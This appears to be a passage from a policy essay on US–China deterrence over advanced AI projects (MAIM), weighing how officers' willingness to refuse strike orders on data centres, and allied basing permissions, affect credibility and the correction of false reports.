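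Secrecy probably makes refusals abroad look rarer than they are, because planning meetings are private. But the difference between refusals abroad and at home is too large for secrecy alone to explain. A soldier facing a crowd, unlike a missile crew, can see the people and may share their language. The law is also clearer at home, because killing peaceful protesters is murder in almost every country.

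### When only one side's officers might refuse

Suppose China's leaders are confident that their missile crews would fire at data centres in Virginia, but suspect that American crews might not fire at those in Inner Mongolia. China's threat under MAIM would then be more believable than America's, and Washington would have more reason than Beijing to hold back its AI project. The difference may be small, because most American officers would probably carry out a strike that the Office of Legal Counsel had approved.

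Chinese officers' obedience would also make a mistaken attack harder to stop. A general who doubts a report about an American AI model risks their career, or worse, by challenging the leader who believes it. Leaders who punish officers for raising doubts hear fewer of them. This may have happened before Russia invaded Ukraine, since Vladimir Putin's government evidently expected to take Kyiv within days.

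Washington therefore shouldn't count on a Chinese officer to question a false report, as Petrov did. If a false report about an American training run reached Xi, the correction would probably have to come from outside his chain of command. American officials could make that easier by arranging inspections or a trusted line of communication in advance, so that Beijing could check the report.

Making American officers as obedient as Chinese ones would make an American first strike more credible, but it wouldn't make the PLA any less likely to attack or help an American president spot a false report. It would also give Chinese leaders a stronger reason to strike first.

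American aircraft attacking China might also need bases in Japan or South Korea, and intelligence from other partners. Those governments could refuse, as London did over the runway at Pristina, and a president can't replace them as he can an admiral. China has few allies whose permission it would need. The United States could avoid the problem by using submarines or flying bombers from its own territory, and then only American officers could refuse.
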